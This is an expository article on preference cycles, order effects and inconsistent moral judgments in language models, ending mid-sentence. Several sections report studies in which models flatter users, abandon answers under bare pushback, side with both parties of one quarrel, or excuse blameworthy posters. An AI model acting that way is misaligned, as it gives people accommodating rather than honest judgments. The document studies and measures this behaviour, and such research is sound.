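# Preference cycles and inconsistent value judgments in conversations with language models

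## Preferences, rankings and how a language model is asked for them

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often answer questions that set one value against another. For example, their advice about a hard conversation may put honesty ahead of kindness, or the reverse. These answers are sometimes inconsistent. A model may put honesty first at the start of a conversation and kindness first ten messages later. It may also rank honesty over kindness, kindness over respect for a person's independence, and respect for independence over honesty, which forms a preference cycle. Decision theory, the study of the reasoning behind choices, supplies tests for detecting such cycles, but theorists developed them with people in mind. Language models produce answers by a different process, and small details in the wording of a question can change the answer.

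In one example, a friend has put two years into a project that is plainly failing and asks for an opinion. The model compares three responses: telling the friend the full truth, including that the project will probably fail (A); sparing the friend's feelings by saying only encouraging things (B); and letting the friend find out alone by offering no opinion (C). The options are defined this narrowly so that they exclude one another. In real life people can tell the truth kindly, and the comparison would mean little if the options overlapped in that way.

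### Preference, indifference and utility

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as an agent's subjective comparison of two options. An agent who strictly prefers A to B does not also prefer B to A. Indifference means holding the two options exactly equal. An agent may also have no ranking of two options, as in the encyclopedia's example of a person who cannot say whether she would rather see the pyramids of Giza destroyed or the giant panda extinct. Completeness excludes such gaps by requiring the agent to rank any two options or hold them exactly equal.

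Transitivity requires that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The full requirement also covers indifference, where it is harder to satisfy. If a thousand cups of coffee are lined up, each with one more grain of sugar than the last, nobody can taste the difference between neighbouring cups. A drinker may therefore be indifferent between each cup and the next, yet clearly prefer the first cup to the last. That breaks transitivity, but it is milder than a preference cycle, in which every step is a strict preference.

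A utility function assigns a number to each option, with higher numbers for preferred options. If the model prefers A to B, B to C and A to C, the numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent these preferences. So do 100, 2 and 1, because only the order matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) states that, for a finite set of options, such a function exists exactly when the preferences are complete and transitive.

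Now suppose the model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A utility function u would have to satisfy all three of these at once:

u(A) > u(B), u(B) > u(C), u(C) > u(A).

If u(A) is 3 and u(B) is 2, then u(C) must be both below 2 and above 3, which is impossible. No other numbers work either, because u(A) > u(B) and u(B) > u(C) imply u(A) > u(C), which contradicts the third condition, u(C) > u(A). The preferences are still complete, since every pair has a winner, so incompleteness does not explain the failure.

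Each choice in a cycle like this can have a decent reason behind it. A may seem better than B because B misleads the friend, B better than C because C withholds support, and C better than A because A takes a decision out of the friend's hands. Philosophers disagree about whether such a cycle is a mistake. Larry Temkin and others see no reason for transitivity to hold when a different feature matters in each comparison. John Broome replies that transitivity is part of the meaning of "better", and that if the comparison changes how an option looks, a full description of the option should include the change.

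Researchers use "coherence" for different sets of requirements. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, call preferences coherent when they are complete and transitive. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, add that if a model picks one outcome over another, it should still pick that outcome after researchers improve the feature that made it attractive. A model could meet the first standard on a fixed list of options but fail the second when the options change.

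Scholars have long disagreed about what a preference is. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choices alone, without reference to states of mind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers and decision theorists instead take a preference to be a judgment that explains a person's choices. For language models, defining preferences by choices is safer. Here, "the model prefers A to B" means that it picks A over B more often than not under stated conditions, and does not assume an inner experience or desire. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) take a similar approach. They test whether any process that ranks values could have produced a model's answers, and leave open what the process was.

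The narrow reading treats a preference as just a choice, so completeness holds automatically whenever the model has to choose. This is a drawback because a model with no ranking of B and C still produces an answer, and that answer looks like a preference.

### How a model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a text, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, by Goldstein, gives the example of the words "long explanations of AI are", after which a model might assign 0.4 to "dull" and 0.3 each to "fascinating" and "irrelevant". The system can always choose the most likely token, so that every run gives "dull", or it can draw one at random according to the probabilities, so that "fascinating" comes up about three times in ten. The draw is controlled by a setting called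 temperature. At zero, the system in effect chooses the most likely token, and higher settings give less likely tokens more of a chance. The system adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the process until the answer is finished.

Suppose a model has a 0.7 probability of giving an answer that favours telling the full truth and a 0.3 probability of giving one that favours a friend's feelings. Someone who asks once will usually read a confident case for the truth, and sometimes an equally confident case for the friend's feelings. Either answer may not show how likely the other was. Random sampling alone can therefore produce a reversal, in which the model gives opposite answers to the same comparison.

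In a conversation, the model reads all the earlier text again at each turn. OpenAI's *Conversation state*, a guide for programmers, describes each request to a model as independent and stateless, so a program creates the conversation by sending the earlier messages along with the new one. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes the same arrangement and adds that the earlier replies need not have come from the model. A researcher can therefore insert a made-up reply that ranks B over A and see what the model answers next.

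A model's context is all the text it reads before it answers, including the conversation so far, though not always in full. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, the company's service can summarise the early part of a long conversation, and chat applications can drop the oldest messages. With some older Claude models, the service also removes the reasoning from previous turns. When such a model answers a third question, its context may show that it chose A over B in answer to the first, but not its reasoning for that choice.

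### Three fresh contexts or one conversation

A user can ask the three questions about the friend in a single conversation or ask each one in a fresh context. In fresh contexts, the answers cannot influence one another because the model has no earlier answers in its context. If repeated asking still keeps producing a cycle, the cycle comes from the model together with the wording of the questions.

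When a model compares options in a single conversation, it can see its earlier answers. If it has picked A over B and B over C, it can pick A over C to match, even if it would have picked C in a fresh context. Goldstein's argument that language models are bound to have intransitive preferences concerns separate prompts. He finds no barrier in principle to coherent answers within a single running context, so he distinguishes the agent of the model from the agent of the context.

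A conversation does not always make a model's answers more consistent. *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) examined 100 conversations with LLaMA-3.1-Instruct and found that the model answered some repeated questions differently depending on the conversation before them. This generally happened more often when the conversation kept to one topic. A model's own earlier replies can also cause errors. In an example from *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026), a model wrote correct code once its previous reply was left out of the context.

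When Mazeika and colleagues placed preference questions after long software engineering logs, the rankings given by GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two OpenAI models, barely changed. But the logs were unrelated to the questions, so the result offers little reassurance about a conversation in which earlier answers concern the same subject. Asking each question in a fresh context is a cleaner test for a cycle, while a running conversation is closer to what users encounter.

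### Forced choices and choice probabilities

A language model that can answer freely may recommend being honest, being gentle and letting a friend draw the conclusion, without ranking them. Researchers who want a ranking use a forced choice, a prompt that tells the model to pick one of two options. Mazeika and colleagues described two states of the world, asked which one the model would prefer, and told it to respond with only "A" or "B". The states ranged from receiving a kayak to a 10% fall in global poverty. Wasson and colleagues showed models two one-sentence descriptions of wrongdoing, asked which was morally worse, and told them to answer with only a number.

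For the friend's project, a prompt might describe the situation, list "1) tell the full truth" and "2) spare the friend's feelings", and ask the model to reply with only the number. The options are numbered so that the letters A, B and C can name the responses. Three responses form three pairs, and the seven moral principles that Wasson and colleagues compared form 21.

The choice probability is the probability that a model picks one option over another under fixed conditions. A single reply is weak evidence of it, but it can be estimated by asking the same question many times. Mazeika and colleagues ran most of their prompts ten times at a temperature of 1, and Ajayi and colleagues ran 20 trials for each pair. If the model picks A over B in 14 of 20 trials, the estimate is 0.7. Estimates from small samples are rough. Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, collected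 40 answers per question and put the standard error at about 0.08 for a choice probability of 0.5, so an even split could easily be estimated as 0.42 or 0.58.

The other way is to read off the probabilities of "1" and "2" before the system randomly draws one, which is possible because the whole answer is one token. Wasson and colleagues did this with five models and rescaled the two probabilities to add up to one. If "1" has a probability of 0.63 and "2" has 0.27, the choice probability for the first option is 0.63 divided by 0.90, or 0.7. Rescaling discarded very little because the two labels together accounted for at least 98% of the probability on average in every model.

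This shortcut has limits. Many companies do not expose the probabilities, which is why Wasson and colleagues left out Claude. The method also records a model's answer before it has done any reasoning, so they ran all five models with reasoning switched off. The most likely first token does not always match the answer that the model would write. *From Retrieval to Weights* (2026) cites research by Wang and colleagues in which the two frequently differed, more so in models that were worse at following instructions. The written answers were also more consistent when the researchers reordered the options. A cycle in first-token probabilities is therefore evidence about a model's immediate answers, and it may not appear when the model reasons first.

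### Swapping the order of the options

A model that always picks the first option would appear to have cyclic preferences. It would pick A when asked "A or B?", B when asked "B or C?", and C when asked "C or A?". These answers form a cycle even though the content of the options had no effect on them. Swapping the order of the options in each question would reverse the cycle.

An order effect is a change in an answer caused only by which option is named first. Such effects are common enough to ruin a study that ignores them. Wasson and colleagues presented 30 sets of comparisons in both orders, and in 26 of them the order alone changed the resulting ranking or which violations of transitivity occurred. A model may also favour a label wherever it appears in the list. *GYROval* (2026) cites evidence that this label bias is stronger than the order effect and that it persists even when models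 are told the options are shuffled.

The standard remedy is to ask in both orders and average the results. A model that always picks the first option then has a choice probability of 0.5 for each option. Mazeika and colleagues consider this correct because they think models express indifference by always picking the first option. For example, when GPT-4o chose between $3,000 and a car, it picked whichever came first. It chose the money in both orders when they raised the sum to $10,000, and the car in both orders when they lowered it to $1,000. Averaging also made their fitted utilities better at predicting held-out choices.

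Won and colleagues are more wary of treating an average of 0.5 as indifference, because a model that always picks the same letter also averages 0.5 when the options are swapped in half the trials. They compare such a model to a student who marks the first answer without reading the question. In one of their dilemmas, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the same letter in all 20 draws under each ordering, for an average of exactly 0.50. Across 18 dilemmas, it always chose the same letter in 61% when accessed through a subscription command-line program, 39% through the raw programming interface, and 22% with reasoning switched on. With reasoning, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's rate fell from 100% to 22%, and its preferences between the options became far more one-sided. Since the habit mostly disappears when the models can reason, it is hard to interpret as settled indifference.

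The car example is convincing because the pattern in GPT-4o's answers disappeared as soon as the sum changed. Without a check like this, an average of 0.5 could mean either a real tie or no engagement with the question at all. Won and colleagues recommend reporting the share of questions on which a model gave the same label in both orders, alongside any summary of how decided its answers are. For the friend's project, that means asking six questions instead of three, each several times, and looking at the two orders separately before averaging.

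## When a changed answer in a conversation reveals a preference cycle

Suppose a user asks whether to tell a friend whose project is failing the full truth (A) or say only encouraging things (B), and the model picks A. Ten messages later the user asks again, and the model picks B. This change from "A over B" to "B over A" is a reversal, not a preference cycle.

Two options cannot form a preference cycle, because strictly preferring A to B rules out preferring B to A at the same time. If a model gives both answers, either its preference changed between them or at least one of the answers did not express a strict preference.

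Three answers about three pairs are more tempting evidence. Say the model picks A over B at turn 1, B over C at turn 2 (C is offering no opinion), and C over A at turn 3. If A ≻₁ B means that the model prefers A to B at turn 1, the transcript contains

A ≻₁ B, B ≻₂ C, C ≻₃ A.

A preference cycle requires a model to prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A at the same turn. If the model expresses these preferences at turns 1, 2, and 3 respectively, a single change of mind could explain them. The model could have ranked the options A, B, C from best to worst at turns 1 and 2, and C, A, B at turn 3. Both rankings are transitive, so the model would not have had circular preferences at any turn.

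The three answers therefore show a cycle only if the preferences stayed fixed between turns. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, stipulates this for the agents in his examples, and remarks that there seems to be nothing irrational about revising one's preferences. In a conversation, nothing guarantees that preferences stay fixed, but one can check whether the model would still give its two earlier answers at turn 3. If it would, its preferences at that turn are cyclic, because a transitive ranking that puts C above A cannot also put A above B and B above C.

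### Other reasons for a changed answer

Sometimes a model changes its answer because the user has given it new information. Suppose the model has recommended encouraging a friend about his project, and the user adds that the friend will put his savings into it next week. The model then recommends telling him the full truth, and it would be a worse adviser if it ignored the new fact. But if a model that had recommended the truth switches to encouragement after the user writes only "I disagree, just be nice to him", the change looks like sycophancy.

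Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, compared how models respond to pressure and to evidence. After a model had answered a factual question, they either suggested a wrong answer and asked "Are you sure?", or supplied a reference note with evidence for the right one. Four small open models often gave up correct answers under pressure and often corrected wrong ones when they saw the evidence. When the same note was presented as the user's own opinion, the share of errors the models corrected fell by 7 to 15 percentage points on average, so even their justified changes of answer depended partly on who supplied the reason.

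The boundary between sycophancy and ordinary updating is less clear than the experiment suggests. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that factual sycophancy is ordinary updating that gives the user's word too much weight for the evidence behind it. In their tests, models also revised their answers in response to claims from outside sources, and deferred to users even when no approval was at stake. When a user writes "I know him, and he can't take it right now," the assertion is also evidence, because the user does know the friend. To call the model's switch sycophantic, one has to judge how much weight that evidence deserved. This is harder than it would be for a factual question, because the choice between honesty and kindness has no answer key.

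A change in description is a subtler case. The user first calls option A "telling him the full truth" and later calls it "crushing the one thing he cares about", and the model moves to B. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), Sauter and Schirmer rewrote moral dilemmas in several ways. One rewrite added vivid detail about suffering, such as "terrified screams", but kept the available actions and the outcomes the same. Nearly all of the 22 models they tested were sensitive to the rewrites, and most shifts made a model 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break a moral rule. A sceptic could still say that screams are information about how much people are suffering. The user has redescribed the option, rather than added a fact, if a careful reader would learn nothing from the new wording.

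An answer can also change because the list of options has changed. Suppose the user adds a fourth response, D (tell the friend the truth and offer to help him plan what comes next), and the model picks it. This doesn't reverse its earlier preference, since it may still prefer A to B. Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, added a compromise and a reframed alternative to 307 two-way dilemmas, and both people and most of the 15 models chose the compromise more often than any other option. The models picked one of the added options 41% of the time when people had written them and 82% when GPT-5 had, while human participants did so 60% and 62% of the time. The two sets covered different dilemmas, so authorship may not explain the whole gap, but the gap is a reason not to read a switch to D as purely a judgement about values.

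Adding an option can also change how a model chooses between the original two. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) tested this on a text-classification task with a model called Jev. Every added option changed the odds between the existing answers. Adding a reworded copy of an existing answer changed the model's top choice in 15% of items, and in 31% of contested ones. Suppose a model picks A 60% of the time and B 40%, and a near-copy of A takes half of A's share. B then leads with 40%, against 30% each for A and its copy. A researcher studying the model's values who compared its top choices before and after would report a reversal, though the model might still pick A over B when offered only those two.

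A model's answer can change even when the user has said nothing new. A user who pastes the same question into a new chat may get B instead of A through sampling noise alone. The model may also pick whichever option comes first, answering "truth" to "truth or encouragement?" and "encouragement" to "encouragement or truth?" Such order effects can be large. In one of the sets Wasson and colleagues tested, xAI's Grok treated physical harm as the worst of seven kinds of wrongdoing, but as only the sixth worst when the researchers reversed the order of the options.

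Now suppose the user argues, without adding new facts, that comfort resting on a falsehood leaves the friend alone with his problem. The model moves from B to A and stays there for the rest of the conversation, whichever option the user names first. It also recommends honesty when the user asks about a cousin's unpublishable novel. This would be a real change of preference in a person, but in a language model the term can mean at most a shift in ranking that lasts for the rest of the context and extends to related comparisons. Chatting does not alter the model's trained parameters, so a new chat would bring back the old answer. Such a shift need not follow an argument. *Model vs. User* (Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues, 2026) measured drift in the values that models expressed over ten turns even when nobody was steering them.

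A context-dependent preference is steadier. In both fresh and long chats, the model always recommends telling the friend the truth when the user is his business partner and encouraging him when the user is his mother. The model has a preference cycle if none of these explanations fits and it keeps picking A over B, B over C and C over A, given the same facts, wording, options and history.

### A test procedure

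Suppose the user in the earlier three-turn transcript had objected after turn 1, "I think that's too harsh." A researcher can run four tests to find out what the third answer means.

1. Ask each pair again in a fresh context, many times, with the wording from the conversation.
2. Ask all three pairs in both orders. At 20 answers for each pair in each order, the first two tests together take 120 requests.
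3. Replay the conversation with the user's objection replaced by a neutral line.
4. Keep the conversation's history and change only the final pair.

The second test doesn't work if the choices are averaged too early. When Wasson and colleagues pooled each model's choices over both orders and six levels of severity, four of the five models appeared to have a transitive ranking. But for three of those four (GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok), the pooled ranking matched none of the rankings from the separate sets of choices.

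The researcher has to decide what counts as a neutral follow-up in the replay. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, compared several follow-ups to factual questions, including a plain "Again, briefly." Asking again or agreeing with the model almost never turned a wrong answer into a right one. Naming an answer often changed the model's answer, with or without the words "you are wrong". An objection that named no alternative made answers unstable without pushing them in a particular direction. So the researcher should replay the conversation with the neutral line, then with bare disagreement, then with the user's preferred option and no disagreement. In a forced choice between two options, the effects of disagreeing and naming an option can't be separated this way, because "that's wrong" already points to the other option. The method works better when all three responses are available.

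The model also has to write its later replies again, because if the researcher removes the objection but keeps the model's "You're right, that was harsh", the pressure is still in the context. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) describes a similar method for the model's own replies. It replaced one earlier reply with a neutral placeholder, kept the recorded user messages, let the model regenerate everything after that point and compared the final results. It also reran the interventions with the largest effects twice, which is sensible because the largest difference in a single run may be partly luck.

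In the fourth test, the researcher copies the conversation up to the last question and asks about A and B in one copy, B and C in another, and C and A in a third. Every copy has the same history, so the preferences cannot have changed between questions, as they could have in the original transcript. This test wouldn't work on people, because they would remember the first question when they heard the second. Since the model may simply match the "A over B" in its history, the researcher should add a run with the earlier answers blanked out, or with the cousin's novel in place of the project.

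| Pattern of results | What it points to |
|---|---|
| Answers to the same pair vary in fresh contexts, whatever the order | Sampling noise around a weak preference or none |
| The choice follows the position of the options | Order effect |
| The neutral line removes the change, and bare disagreement brings it back | Sycophancy |
| The neutral line removes the change, and only the user's facts bring it back | New information |
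| The change disappears when the researcher restores the original wording or list of options | Changed description or different set of options |
| The final history gives a new transitive ranking that carries over to similar cases | Real change of preference |
| Each kind of situation has its own stable ranking in fresh contexts | Context-dependent preference |
| All three pairs form a cycle in fresh contexts, in each order | Preference cycle under that wording |
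| Fresh contexts give a transitive ranking, but copies of one history give a cycle | Preference cycle within that context |

Real results will often fit more than one row. A model can have both an order effect and a cycle, and an objection can contain a good reason and also exert pressure. Noise and order effects do not explain all intransitivity. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) reports significant intransitivity in every combination of model and task, even with the prompt and order held fixed, though it finds that a mixture of rankings often explains this better than one noisy ranking.

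### Which differences make a different option

All of these tests depend on A being the same option at turn 3 as at turn 1. Suppose A is telling the truth about a project and B is encouragement. If the model advises B and the user praises the project, telling the truth the next day means admitting that the praise was false. This later A seems to be a different option from the original A. A model that prefers the original A to B, B to C, and C to the later A has a transitive ranking of four options rather than a cycle.

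Philosophers call this the individuation of options. *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* (Filipović, 2024) discusses John Broome's example of Maurice, who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome because cities bore him, and prefers Rome to mountaineering because mountains frighten him. Yet he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because turning down the mountains to stay at home would be cowardly. If staying at home with and without cowardice are two different outcomes, Maurice's preferences don't form a cycle. He ranks home without cowardice first, then Rome, then mountaineering, and home with cowardice last.

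The objection is that anyone can use this manoeuvre. Filipović imagines an investor, Herb, who cares only about returns but prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen and Volkswagen to Fiat, because he hates the idea of Fiat when Volkswagen is the alternative. Herb can split "Fiat" into Fiat-offered-with-Renault and Fiat-offered-with-Volkswagen, which makes his preferences transitive too. If every such difference creates a separate option, no set of choices can violate transitivity, and the requirement rules nothing out. Tests of language models could never find a violation either, since two prompts about different pairs always name at least one different alternative.

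Broome replies by restricting the splitting: two outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Cowardice counts because it makes staying at home worse, but Volkswagen's presence on the list doesn't, because it has no effect on Fiat's returns. Broome accepts that a theory of rationality must then treat some preferences as unreasonable in themselves, even if they are consistent with the person's other preferences.

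Gustafsson's rule is close to Broome's. It treats two outcomes as the same exactly when rationality requires indifference between them. The rules differ if some outcomes are so unlike each other that rationality requires not ranking them at all. Broome's rule would treat such outcomes as the same, because no preference between them would be rational. Gustafsson finds that implausible, and his rule treats them as different.

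Gustafsson also explains how Maurice could still fail the test. Maurice may reasonably care about cowardice, but the list of alternatives matters only insofar as it affects whether his choice is cowardly. So he could, in principle, be offered a choice between mountaineering and staying at home without cowardice. If he would choose mountaineering even then, he has a cycle that no splitting of the alternatives can remove.

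The same reasoning applies to "A after I have advised B". Gustafsson argues that having adopted a plan is not in itself a reason to stick to it. Similarly, the model's earlier advice to choose B does not in itself make A a new option, but praise that the friend has already heard does. A researcher can separate the two by writing one history in which the user has acted on the advice and another in which the user has not yet spoken to the friend. If the model picks C over A only in the first history, it is responding to a real difference in consequences. If it picks C over A in both, and still prefers A to B and B to C, its preferences still form a cycle.

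Filipović doubts that any such rule can settle every case. He changes the example so that Maurice would feel silly, rather than cowardly, turning down the mountains and then watching a documentary about them at home. Whether silliness counts, as cowardice did, depends on whether the feeling makes the outcome worse in a way that Maurice may reasonably care about, which is already in dispute. Filipović would rather stop splitting outcomes and accept that transitivity is a requirement only in some domains.

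The friend's case has the same problem. Suppose the model prefers silence to the truth because telling the friend takes a decision away from him. Arguably, telling him does that whatever the user's other option was, so the feature belongs to A in every comparison and there is no reason to split A into separate options. Someone who thinks that telling him is presumptuous only when silence was available will disagree, and repeating the prompts won't settle the disagreement. A researcher can decide which differences count before seeing the answers, and report any cycle relative to that decision.

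### The doctor and the grieving relative

Suppose a model advises a doctor to give a patient a bleak prognosis plainly, and explains that honesty comes before kindness here. Later in the conversation, the user mentions an aunt whose husband has just died and who wants to know whether he suffered at the end. He did, but the model says that kindness comes first and suggests a gentle answer that leaves this out.

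As a ranking of two abstract values, the changed answer is a reversal. It cannot be a cycle, because a cycle needs at least three values. Someone could make it look like one by combining "honesty over kindness" from the doctor's case, "kindness over respect for independence" from the aunt's, and "respect for independence over honesty" from a third. But that combination would not show that the model holds all three preferences in any single situation.

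On a charitable reading, the model's preference varies with context because the patient has decisions to make that depend on the prognosis, while the aunt has nothing left to decide. Broome's rule would plausibly admit that kind of difference. But the model may be responding to something shallower, such as the word "doctor". To find out, a researcher can vary the speaker (doctor or family member) separately from the listener's situation (a decision pending or none). The most informative of the four combinations is the one in which the widow asks a doctor whether her husband suffered. If the model recommends kindness there, and honesty when a family member knows something that bears on a pending decision, its ranking depends on whether the listener has a decision to make. If it recommends honesty whenever a doctor is speaking, the preference still depends on context, but it can be defended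 only by appeal to a special duty of doctors to be candid. If paraphrasing the question changes the result, the model may have no stable ranking.

Sauter and Schirmer used a simpler version of this design. They changed one feature of a dilemma at a time, ran each scenario in an isolated session and collected 60 answers per scenario, across three phrasings and both orders. Replacing a stranger with a family member made most models more willing to break a rule. The 132 people in their survey shifted in the same direction, by about 12 percentage points, so such a shift does not by itself show incoherence. But people reacted most strongly to relationships, while an explicit statement of the benefits had the largest effect on most models. A model that agreed with people about the original dilemmas did not necessarily respond to the changes as they did.

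In the conversation about the aunt, it also helps to ask the model again what the doctor should do. If the model goes back to recommending honesty, it holds both rankings in the same conversation. If it now recommends that the doctor be kind as well, the talk about the aunt has shifted its ranking for the rest of that context. If it changes its advice only after the user says "you're contradicting yourself", it may have given up a defensible distinction merely to agree, which can be tested by replaying the conversation with a neutral line in place of the accusation.

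## How value judgments change over the turns of a conversation

A model that changes its verdict at turn ten might also have changed it if asked the same question again in a fresh context. Experiments on conversations therefore need a baseline for how often verdicts change when nothing morally relevant has changed.

### Flips without a conversation

One such baseline comes from van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*. They took 2,939 posts from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask strangers who was in the wrong. Four models gave each post one of five verdicts: the narrator is at fault, the other person is, everyone is, no one is, or there is too little information. Another model then rewrote the posts while keeping the conflict the same. The mildest rewrites removed a sentence, added an irrelevant one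 or changed a trivial detail such as the weather. Overall, these three kinds of edit changed 7.5% of verdicts.

In the table, "self-disagreement" is the share of unedited posts to which a model failed to give the same verdict three times.

| Model | Self-disagreement | Trivial edits | Persuasive cue added | Retold from another point of view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 7.3% | 12.1% | 17.2% |
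| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 7.1% | 10.7% | 22.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 8.2% | 10.6% | 27.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 9.8% | 7.6% | 10.0% | 30.2% |
| All four | 8.3% | 7.5% | 10.8% | 24.3% |

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva treat the 7.5% flip rate as mostly noise, because the models disagreed with themselves about as often. This comparison probably understates the effect of the edits. They counted a model as disagreeing with itself on a post if any of three runs differed, but they ran each edited post only once and compared that verdict with the majority verdict on the original. If a model's answer varies at random between two verdicts, a new run differs from the majority only one-third to two-thirds as often as three runs fail to agree. Noise alone would therefore flip about 3 to 6% of verdicts. For GPT-4.1 it would flip 1 to 3%, but the trivial edits flipped 7.3%. Still, if fewer than about one in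 ten verdicts change over a conversation, the conversation may have caused few of those changes.

The larger rates in the table also matter, because users who return to a question rarely repeat it word for word. Retelling a post in the third person, or as a first-person story without the forum's conventions, flipped 24.3% of verdicts. Asking for the explanation before the verdict, rather than after, changed 22.8% of verdicts on unedited posts. Both changes can easily occur in the same conversation.

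Flips were also much more common in close cases. Across all the rewrites, 54% of "no one at fault" verdicts flipped, compared with 9% of "other person at fault" verdicts. An experiment with hard dilemmas will therefore find more reversals than one with easy dilemmas, whatever happens in the conversation.

### Pushback on moral questions

In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) measured how far, and in which direction, models' answers to moral dilemmas moved after a challenge. Earlier experiments on pushback often counted the correct answers a model abandoned, but moral dilemmas have no agreed answer. Wang and Koch gave eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, 78 dilemmas to answer on a scale from 1 (strongly prefer one option) to 7 (strongly prefer the other). They then showed the models each dilemma again, with a note of the model's most likely earlier answer and an argument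 for a particular position on the other side of the scale.

Every model except DeepSeek-V3.2 moved much more readily to positions near its original answer than to distant ones. Suppose a model is asked whether one may break a promise to prevent serious harm, with higher numbers meaning yes, and its most likely answer is 5. An argument for 3 is two points away, and an argument for 1 is four points away. At two points, most of the probability that the original answer lost went to the position argued for: 70% of it in Claude Sonnet 4.5, 73% in GPT-5.4-mini and 80% in Qwen-3.7-Max. At four points or more, the original answer still lost probability, but almost none of it went to the position argued for. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never adopted that position in 157 trials at these distances. DeepSeek-V3.2, by contrast, moved more for distant arguments.

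A model that agreed with whoever spoke last would have moved regardless of distance. But distance is hard to separate from the strength of the original preference, because a model that starts at 5 needs to move only two points to cross to the other side, while one that starts at 7 needs to move four. Wang and Koch adjusted for how extreme and how confident the first answer was. Greater distance still went with less movement in seven of the eight models, though the effect was statistically significant in only five. Whether distance or the strength of the original preference explains the pattern, pushback reverses weak preferences fairly easily and strong ones rarely.

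Every challenge in the experiment came with a persuasive argument, so the experiment cannot separate sycophancy from a response to reasons. Doing so would require challenges that express disagreement without an argument. Some trials included the note about the earlier answer but no argument, which makes it possible to separate the effect of the argument from the effect of the reminder. When Wang and Koch repeated the procedure with 17 factual questions on four models, the distance pattern did not appear, and Qwen-3.7-Max did not change its answers at all, so the models were evidently not just following the most recent text in the prompt.

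The number of objectors also matters. In another of their experiments, a model gave its view, read arguments from three other copies of itself and then answered again. The more capable models kept their answers when a majority disagreed but changed them when all three did. A user's report of what other people think has a similar effect. In the Reddit posts, adding a sentence in which others blamed the narrator raised the share of verdicts against the narrator by 4.3 percentage points. Neither experiment settles whether these changes are sycophancy or a fair response to evidence.

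Users who defend themselves can receive harsher verdicts. One man asked whether he was wrong to question his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, which made her anxious. When Van Nuenen and Sachdeva replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here," three of the four models switched from blaming no one to blaming him. Across all the posts, adding such self-justification raised the share of verdicts against the narrator by 1.9 points. These statements appeared in the opening message, so the results show how self-justification affects a model's first verdict, not how a model responds when a user objects to a verdict.

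### One quarrel told from both sides

*Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduced ELEPHANT, a set of tests for excessive flattery and agreement in personal advice. One test used 2,000 posts from the same Reddit forum, all with a top comment that blamed the poster. Eight models cleared the poster in 42% of these cases on average, with a range of 18% to 65% across models. For example, GPT-4o cleared someone who had found no bins in a park and left bags of rubbish hanging on a branch.

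This result shows leniency, but a lenient judge can still be consistent. A later ELEPHANT test is more relevant because it gives the model the same conflict from each party's side. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) treats siding with both parties as the clearest sign of excessive accommodation, because it requires inconsistent moral judgments. According to van Nuenen and Sachdeva, Cheng and colleagues found that models affirmed both sides in nearly half of cases.

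The verdicts are inconsistent only if each one blames the other party. If "not at fault" is the only alternative to "at fault", a model can clear both people without contradiction, because it may be that neither did wrong. The two accounts also differ in who is telling the story, and retelling alone flipped 24.3% of verdicts in the Reddit experiment. The rate of nearly half is well above that, which suggests that models do favour the speaker, although the two rates come from different tests and are not strictly comparable.

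The two sides of the quarrel go into separate prompts, so the test shows a reversal between contexts rather than a change over time. It gives little evidence of what happens when one user presents both sides in turn. The other ELEPHANT scores have the same limit. *FIGS* (2026) points out that they rate single replies, whereas over several turns a sycophantic model usually weakens an earlier judgment under pressure.

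### Sticking to an earlier answer

A model's earlier answer can also make it less likely to change its mind. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, asked models which of two latitudes was right for a given city. They then passed on advice from a supposed second model, along with that model's accuracy, and asked for a final answer. They left the first answer in the context in half the trials and replaced it with "xx" in the other half.

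Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, changed its answer in 32.5% of trials when its first answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible. When the advice contradicted its first answer, the rates were 85.0% with that answer hidden and 39.2% with it visible. When there was no advice and the first answer was visible, it never changed its answer. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview also kept their first answers more often when those answers were visible.

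To test whether the model was just copying the earlier text, Kumaran and colleagues gave it an easy task, picking the even number out of two, and replaced its answer with the wrong one. The model changed the planted answer in 74.5% of trials, compared with 8.8% when its own answer was visible, so it was still processing the question. When they told the model that the visible answer had come from a different model, its tendency to keep a visible answer disappeared. It changed the answer in 33.2% of trials when the answer was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden. The effect therefore depended on the context presenting the answer as the model's own.

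The same models overreacted to contradiction. Suppose a model is 75% confident in answer b, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time picks a. By Bayes' rule, the model's confidence in b should fall to

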